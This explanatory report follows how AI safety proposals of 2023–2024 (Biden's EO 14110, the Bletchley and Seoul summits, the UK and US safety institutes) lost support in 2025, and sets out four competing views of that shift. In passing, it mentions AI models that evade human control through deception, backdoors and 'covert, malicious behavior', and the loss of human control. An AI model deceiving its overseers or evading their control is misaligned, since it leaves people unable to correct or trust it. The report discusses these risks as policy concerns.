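# AI governance proposals that lost their sponsors when policy turned from safety to innovation in 2025

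## The proposals on the table at the end of 2024

In 2023 and 2024 governments began to build a system of oversight for the most advanced AI. President Biden signed an executive order, Britain and South Korea hosted international summits, and the British and American governments each opened an institute to test new models. Very little of this was legislation. Most of it rested on a president's instructions, joint statements by ministers, or promises that companies could drop without penalty. When policy turned from safety towards innovation in 2025, many of these measures lost the officials who had backed them. Knowing who backed each measure at the end of 2024, and on what legal basis, makes it easier to follow what happened to it.

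### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the best models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify by 2026. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) likewise defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models".

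A company needs to know before it trains a model whether a legal duty will apply, but nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it exists. The amount of computation is easier to predict, which is why rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold only approximates capability. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold can miss a small but dangerous model.

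### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed EO 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Safety is only the first of its eight principles. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The order also addresses faster visas for AI researchers and advice for employers who monitor staff with AI.

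The order's most intrusive requirement for companies was a reporting duty. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order lists three such threats: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies would have to report their training plans, how they protect the model's weights (its learned numbers), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

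Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that maximum, a cluster at the threshold would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so several weeks is more realistic.

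Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Some Republicans in Congress called this a misuse of the act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

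Two other parts of the order dealt with synthetic DNA and discrimination. Commercial suppliers sell synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen. Biden had the White House science office write a framework for screening orders and customers, and he told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that follow it. This requirement did not cover buyers without federal funding. On discrimination, the order told the Justice Department to coordinate civil-rights enforcement, the Labor Department to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department to write guidance on tenant-screening software. Much of this explained how existing statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, apply to AI, and those statutes did not depend on the order.

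### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, attended along with the European Union. In their declaration, they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, but made no more specific commitments. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, joined leading AI companies in a separate statement on *Safety Testing* (2023).

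The second summit took place in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Australian government's copy of the texts, records that leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent to build an international network for AI safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, signed a longer statement in which they promised to work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France.

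Sixteen companies made voluntary pledges in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, joined even though its government had not signed the ministers' statement.

Governments had already included innovation in the Bletchley and Seoul documents before policy turned sharply towards it in 2025. At Bletchley they wrote of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and at Seoul leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals".

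### Two safety institutes

The UK government opened its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) on the last day of the Bletchley summit, making an existing taskforce permanent. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research and share information. The government also stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

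Its main tool was pre-release review, in which a government or other outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. In Britain this review was voluntary. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing had not yet given the AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

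The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the same week as EO 14110 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it examine major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A year after the order, the department reported that the institute had staff and a consortium of about 280 members, and had completed one pre-deployment test of a new advanced model.

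The institute helped carry out EO 14110, but Commerce had created it under powers it already had, so revoking the order would not by itself close the institute. No statute protected it either. ARI had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, that asked Congress to authorise the institute. Members of both parties sponsored bills to do so, but Congress had not passed one by the end of 2024.

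### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered a general account of periods like this one, when so much happened in about a year. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often before anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of leadership, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood.

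A policy can be adopted when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called such a period a policy window. A crisis or an election can open one. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their favoured solution to the problem of the day. They have to be quick, because most windows close before anyone uses them (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

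The events of 2023 fit the multiple streams model of policymaking reasonably well. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the problem to ministers' attention; Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment for humanity". Researchers already had proposals for testing models, and Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, were willing to act. The US election of November 2024 then changed the politics but left the problem and the proposals much as they were.

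Proposals can survive after the opportunity to enact them has ended, as when parts of a failed bill turn up years later in another bill. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces a passage in which Kingdon compares the world of specialists to a "policy primeval soup" where ideas float, fade and recombine.

The model explains how an issue reaches the agenda better than it explains why a government then adopts a policy or fails to, as Signé (2026) shows in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review of the field. Later scholars have therefore split the policy window in two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for the decision itself. On that reading, the federal reporting rule had reached the agenda but was still awaiting a decision when the government changed.

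Signé also describes research on framing, the reason publicly given for a policy, such as safety, innovation, competitiveness or national security. In a 2024 study of social media and Congress, Daniel Schiff found that public attention to AI influenced policymakers when the discussion was about economics but not ethics. If that holds more widely, changing a proposal's framing may affect its chances even when its content stays the same.

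### What counts as stranded

Researchers who apply Kingdon's model often use the same words for different things. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis take this complaint seriously in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. "Lost its sponsor" could just as easily be used to mean different things, so the terms need to be defined.

A sponsor is a government, agency, legislator or international body with the power and the will to carry a proposal forward. A think tank or a company can keep an idea in circulation but does not count as a sponsor. A proposal is stranded if it had a sponsor, lost it and found no other, and no one tried the proposal and rejected it on its merits.

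- A defeated proposal got its hearing and lost. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He gave reasons, among them that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people use them.
- A dormant proposal still sits with an agency that could resume it, but nobody is working on it. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models on their machines. It never issued a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump's general freeze on new regulations paused the proposal pending review.
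- A moved proposal finds a sponsor in another government or institution. Political scientists speak of "venue shopping" when advocates seek out the new forum deliberately. California, for instance, passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers report serious safety incidents to the state.
- A recast proposal stays alive under a new rationale, with its content the same or altered. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists AI-enabled cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI as additions to its original work on model safety.

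The condition about merits is the hardest to apply. Trump revoked EO 14110 as a whole, which is weak evidence that anyone evaluated and rejected a particular measure in it, such as DNA screening, because the order contained dozens of unrelated instructions. The revocation could still be read as a rejection of everything in the order. A measure would count as defeated if an official had reviewed it and dropped it for stated reasons. The date also matters, since a proposal with no sponsor in 2025 may have found one by 2026.

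How vulnerable a proposal is to losing its sponsor depends on its legal basis. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Of the eight proposals below, export controls on AI chips had the firmest legal basis, because Commerce issues them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and did not rely on EO 14110. A treaty or international agency for frontier AI had the weakest. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, had opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but that convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No major government was sponsoring a treaty on frontier models, so that proposal had no sponsor to lose.

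| Proposal | Sponsor in late 2024 | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting by developers | White House and Commerce Department | Executive order, citing the Defense Production Act; permanent rule proposed but unfinished |
| Government testing of models | US AISI and UK AISI | Voluntary agreements with companies; no statute for either institute |
| Agreed international risk thresholds | The 27 countries and the EU that signed the Seoul ministers' statement | Political statement, alongside a voluntary pledge by companies |
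| Network of safety institutes | Commerce Department, with the other signatories of the Seoul statement of intent | Political statement |
| Treaty or international agency | No major government for frontier AI; the Council of Europe for a human-rights convention | None for frontier AI; the convention was open for signature but not yet in force |
| Chip controls | Commerce Department | Statute (Export Control Reform Act of 2018) and regulations under it |
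| Biosecurity screening | White House science office and agencies that fund research | Executive order, applied through conditions on federal funding |
| Rules on discrimination | White House and the Justice, Labor and housing departments | Executive order for the new guidance; older civil-rights statutes beneath it |

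## What changed in 2025: the revoked order, the Paris summit and the renamed institutes

### January 20: the revocation

Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revoking order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, appeared in the Federal Register (2025) eight days later as Executive Order 14148. Section 2 lists 78 orders and memoranda. EO 14110 is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

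Trump's order revoking EO 14110, Biden's executive order on AI, included no specific reason for doing so. In its opening section he attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but did not mention AI. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order in their July 2024 platform, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. They objected to the order as a whole rather than to any particular measure in it.

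The revocation ended a set of presidential instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done under them. Trump therefore told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all such actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. He also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including one on AI from October 2024, and recommend which to cancel.

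### January 23: Executive Order 14179

Three days later Trump signed EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt only with AI. Its one-sentence policy section makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only once, in the title of EO 14110.

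EO 14148 revoked EO 14110. Secondary accounts differ on which order did so, probably because of how EO 14179 is drafted. Its first section contains the words "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section revokes anything by name, and section 5 refers to EO 14110 as already revoked.

In EO 14179, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House published in July. He also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies, 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

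Section 5 required Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110 and identify any action that was, or might be, an obstacle to the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that could not happen at once, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

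This review came closer than anything else in either order to judging measures on their merits. Even so, reviewers had to ask whether a measure stood in the way of American dominance in AI, not whether it worked. Trump did not require them to publish their findings, so an agency could drop a measure without the public learning why. But he had included national security among the policy's goals, so officials who wanted to keep a measure could argue that it served that goal.

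### Why agency actions can outlive an order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work under him, and they no longer have to follow it once a later president revokes it. But a statute usually also authorized what they did while the order was in force, and revoking the order doesn't change the statute. Both January orders contain a standard clause preserving "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency".

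How much survives depends on how far the agency had got.

- If it had not yet started on an instruction, the instruction lapses. The agency may still be free to do the work under its own powers, but nobody is telling it to.
- A proposed rule binds no one, and the agency can withdraw it or simply never finish it.
- Guidance stays in place until the agency takes it down, which needs little more than a notice.
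- A final regulation has the force of law. To repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain itself. The Supreme Court enforced this in 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm among others, when it ruled that the Reagan administration had not adequately justified scrapping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts.
- A voluntary agreement with a company, or an office inside a department, continues until someone with authority over it ends it.

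Section 5 of EO 14179 only makes sense if some actions taken under EO 14110 survived its revocation, because otherwise agency heads would have had nothing left to suspend. The two OMB memoranda, for example, stayed in force after January 20 until OMB replaced them in April.

In practice, however, the protection was weak. Under EO 14110, agencies had mostly produced guidance, reports and proposals, which are easy to undo. Trump's orders, like most executive orders, also include a clause denying anyone the right to enforce them in court, so a company or campaign group could not use them to demand that the review be fair or even that it take place.

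### February 10 and 11: the Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the third AI summit, in Paris. France had dropped "Safety" from the title and named it the AI Action Summit in 2024, before the American election. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: AI in the public interest, jobs, culture and innovation, global governance, and trust in AI. Severe risks, the main subject at Bletchley, were now one of many topics under "trust in AI".

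The change of agenda therefore began before Trump took office, and it was partly a French decision. Vice President JD Vance made it sharper. Near the start of his speech, he told the other leaders that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he said had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

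Vance made four main points. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. He also said the administration would pursue growth that favoured workers, with AI making people more productive and never replacing them.

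Vance opposed safety regulation partly because, he argued, the loudest demands for it often come from companies that already dominate the market. Governments should therefore ask whether a proposed rule would protect the public or those companies. He also said that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a rebuke to Europe, and much of it was. Vance complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". He gave as examples the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection regulation, the GDPR, neither of which is mainly about AI.

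Vance still supported some controls. He called for international rules that would foster AI "rather than strangles it", and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. The speech had no legal force, and Vance announced no new measures in it. But it made clear to other governments that any proposal presented as safety regulation would have trouble finding a sponsor in Washington, while a proposal about security might still find one.

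### The Paris statement

The summit ended with a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The official English text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
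- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The Paris summit's concrete actions mostly concerned the public interest, energy and jobs. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on employment.

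The Paris statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. But the only specific risk its signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The statement did not mention frontier models, pre-release testing, the safety institutes or the risk thresholds promised at Seoul.

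The statement created no legal duties. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice to member states, records its approval as an "NBI", short for "non-binding instrument". The notice also shows that the member states finished voting on the evening of February 6, four days before the summit opened and before Vance spoke. His speech therefore cannot explain why the text says so little about severe risks, though earlier American pressure in the negotiations might partly explain it.

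### The two refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. Both had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and each was home to one of the two leading safety institutes.

The American government did not give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so Vance's speech is the best guide to them. In Britain, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, initially told Computer Weekly only that the country would sign initiatives that were in its national interest. Downing Street gave more specific reasons later that day. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, it said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". Asked about Washington, the spokesman said, "This isn't about the US."

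The science minister, Vallance (2025), gave the same two reasons in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on February 26, and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated them almost word for word when writing to a fellow peer in July, and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

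Taken at face value, Britain's objection was that the statement was too weak, while the American objection seems to have been that it was too close to regulation. The text partly supports the British complaint. A footnote in the French presidency's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That excludes military uses, but the signatories could still have addressed criminal or terrorist misuse of commercial models, and they did not.

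However, officials' reuse of an agreed sentence for five months is weak evidence of the government's motive. It shows that the government had a settled position, but not whether a wish to stay close to the new administration in Washington also influenced that position.

### How many signed

The official list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French-language version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same 60. Press reports give several different totals.

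Some of the confusion probably comes from the Élysée's own English release of the same day, which has 73 numbered entries. Estonia appears twice, Cambodia is missing, and the last 15 entries are organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer group. With the organisations removed and the two mistakes corrected, the list has 58 countries. Other published figures match neither official list. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* counts 61 countries plus the two unions, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 at one point.

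About twice as many countries signed in Paris (58) as at Bletchley (28). The Paris signatories include all 27 EU members and China, which had stayed out of the ministers' statement at Seoul. Six of the Bletchley countries are missing: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The absence of the last four drew far less attention. A missing country did not necessarily refuse to sign, since its government may not have taken part.

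### February 14: the AI Security Institute

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. No statute had created the institute, so Kyle could change its name or its priorities without a vote in Parliament.

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release also announced a partnership with Anthropic aimed at better public services and economic growth.

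Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both claims are partly right. When the UK government set out the institute's scope in 2023, it wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope" and chose four areas for early testing: capabilities that could help criminals or attackers, harms to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Harms to society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so dropping bias narrowed the original plan. Freedom of speech was not among the 2023 priorities, although disinformation was. Explicitly excluding it looks like a political gesture. Vance had raised free speech in Paris three days earlier, but nothing in the release connects the two.

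The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle returned to the subject ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore this. He also told the committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, and that he had instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

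### June: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In early June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department had apparently considered keeping "safety" in the name, since an earlier draft reportedly called the new body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His plans for CAISI were less dramatic. It would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for risks to national security. Like Kyle, Lutnick could make the change by announcement, and it neither added to nor reduced his legal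 power over companies.

The mission statements changed as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UK | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" | "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI"; also develop and test ways to reduce those risks |
| US | Advance the science of AI safety, on the principles that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science" | Serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing; evaluate "demonstrable risks"; assess American and rival systems; oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

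The British wording comes from the web pages of the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute. The second page is undated, so the new sentence may have been written after the name changed. The new sentence is not obviously narrower than the old one. It uses "security" only in the institute's name, and "the risks posed by advanced AI" could cover nearly everything in the 2023 plan. The institute has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of the British government.

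The American mission changed more. Lutnick limited the national security tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These roughly match two of the three threats in EO 14110 but omit the third, a model that evades human control through deception. The nearest equivalent is an instruction to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior", but it applies to the AI systems of America's adversaries. "Such as" leaves room for other risks, so CAISI could still study deception in American models if its leaders chose to.

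CAISI's last listed task has no counterpart in the British documents. Lutnick told it to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. When the U.S. Department of Commerce published the old institute's strategy in May 2024, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, also wanted the United States to shape the rules for AI, but "in concert with our partners around the world". Those partners included the EU, whose AI Act was already taking effect in stages when Lutnick made his announcement.

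## Four views of what the shift did

Within a week of the Paris summit, politicians, companies and campaigners were giving incompatible accounts of the turn away from safety. Some called it a correction and others a loss. A third view was that only the names had changed, and a fourth was that governments had kept the work on weapons and hacking and given up the rest.

Most of the people whose views appear here spoke in February 2025 or, about CAISI, that June. They were partly predicting, because nobody could yet see what would become of the proposals. Hardly any of them set out a formal argument, so the numbered premises reconstruct the strongest case from speeches, press statements and, in one instance, a legal brief.

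### A correction

The Trump administration argued that Biden had held back a vital industry to prevent harms that might never happen, and had stretched the law to do it.

1. AI could transform the economy, but only if developers are free to take risks.
2. The earlier rules answered speculative harms, or served political aims under the name of safety.
3. China would not accept the same limits, so American limits would cost the United States its lead.
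4. Biden imposed the main duty on companies under an emergency law that Congress had written for other purposes.
5. Removing the rules therefore corrected a mistake, and the country lost little of value.

In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel. He told the Paris summit that a new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking the necessary risks. He cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black as an example of what he considered politics presented as responsibility. Lutnick made a similar complaint about censorship when he announced CAISI, but the statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce does not identify any rule responsible for it.

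The argument about China came mainly from David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks responded that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was good evidence that the race would be close. But a Chinese company can catch up for reasons unrelated to American reporting rules, so R1 did little to show that the order had slowed anyone down.

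Sacks kept making the case after the order was revoked. He told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that the industry was "losing this perception battle" to "AI doomerism", as CIO Dive reported. By January 2026 his targets were state legislatures and public opinion. At Davos that month he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states". *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that he also cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

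Outside government, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the Paris speech as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation. Some in this camp thought Britain had not gone far enough. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, regretted that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped organisations use AI.

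### The argument about the Defense Production Act

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the legal case in detail. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or administration" of the act. Mehra concedes that this language is broad and that Biden could plausibly point to it. But the reports have to serve the act's purpose, which is to ensure the country has the goods and services it needs for national defence. The act defines national defence to include military and energy production, stockpiling, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

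Mehra then compares Biden's use of the act for AI with earlier uses. Truman used it to expand industry for the Korean War, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump and Biden to get COVID-19 vaccines made. In each case the country needed more of something tangible, whereas AI was not in short supply and Biden was asking for information. Mehra applies the same test to both parties, and finds that Trump exceeded the act when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open and that Biden exceeded it when he used it for baby formula.

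A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read general statutory wording as granting a power of great economic or political significance. In Mehra's view, the order also harmed what the act protects, because compute thresholds and compulsory disclosure slow American developers in a race with China.

The brief is weaker on the purpose of the reporting duty. Mehra says the duty aimed to counter "generic societal harms" and quotes passages on fraud, discrimination and displaced workers, but those come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The duty itself covered models that Biden had defined by dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which are much closer to national defence. The act also lets a president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence,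 which might have covered some of the reports.

No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. Mehra also thought Trump could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, as long as he tied the requirement to defence capabilities, specific threats and tangible defence needs. So even if Mehra is right about the statute, the argument supports narrowing the reporting duty rather than abolishing it.

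### Does safety slow innovation?

Critics of the correction view mostly disputed its assumption that safety and innovation conflict. Under Biden, the U.S. Department of Commerce had defended US AISI by saying, "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation". Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued that a country that rushes out untrustworthy models without adequate review will "scare away individual and institutional customers".

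Someone who thinks the rules were a mistake can reply that companies will test their models without a government order if safety helps them sell their products. They can also cite Vance's suspicion of incumbents who ask for safety rules to answer the point that large companies supported the safety institutes.

That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show whether a particular rule is good. Bove notes that in November 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves and asked for "responsible and thoughtful regulation". Vance could dismiss this as an incumbent protecting its position. But the developers of the most capable models also know the most about the dangers of those models, so a government that discounts whatever they ask for will sometimes discount a sound warning.

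### John Tasioulas: less talk of extinction, more regulation

The philosopher John Tasioulas, writing with Cofone and Green, also welcomed the turn away from safety, for reasons the Trump administration would not have shared. In *Expert Comment*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, they called the Paris declaration "a welcome shift away from the 'AI safety' rhetoric, focused on existential threats". They liked its attention to human rights, inclusivity, sustainability and "especially, the future of work".

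They wanted more regulation, of a different kind, and argued that Vance's own principles called for it. If he cared about fairness to smaller companies, he should want strong antitrust enforcement. If he wanted AI to raise wages, he would need labour protections, unions with some say over how employers use AI, and incentives for tools that help workers do their jobs. They doubted that the administration would provide any of this. Lina Khan, the competition regulator whom Vance had admired, was leaving, and her successor had signalled a retreat from her policies.

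The declaration offered little even on fundamental rights. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about them. She thought words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared understanding of them.

The consultant Mike Bracken was more hopeful in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. He said the summits that matter produce "institutions, money, change and delivery", and pointed to a new public-interest AI foundation and a coalition on sustainability. These address Galissaire's concerns about energy and public access to AI, but neither gave workers or citizens any new rights. Tasioulas and his colleagues would probably have agreed with this criticism, since they too called the summit a missed opportunity and said the world still urgently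 needed a "global regulatory moment".

### A loss

People who saw the shift as a loss were usually worried about the most capable models and how fast they were improving.

1. Advanced AI could soon cause catastrophic harm, because people misuse it or because it escapes human control.
2. Companies had promised to manage these risks, but nobody outside the companies could make them keep their promises.
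3. Biden's order, the institutes and the summits were the beginnings of an outside check.
4. Governments dropped or weakened these measures with nothing ready to replace them.
5. Because AI was advancing quickly, a delay of even a year or two would be costly.

Anthropic stressed the time pressure most. In a statement calling the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", it predicted systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. It welcomed the safety plans that companies had published, but argued that governments should enforce transparency about them. It also asked governments to work with outside evaluators to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of autonomous AI. Anthropic agreed with Sacks that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, and considered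 closer oversight compatible with that aim.

The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that focuses on extreme risks. He told Davies that the declaration's "appeasing words" were "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, his group had urged countries not to sign. Tegmark saw the weak text itself as the loss and blamed it for the refusals to sign. His explanation fits the reasons Downing Street gave, but it fits Vance's speech badly because Vance was objecting to too much regulation.

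Others in this camp cared more about accountability than about superintelligent machines. Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI in the public interest. She told Computer Weekly that the Paris statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits" and contained no tools for holding companies to account. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute asked who gains from an absence of regulation. She gave everyday examples, such as an opaque system that fires a worker without giving a reason.

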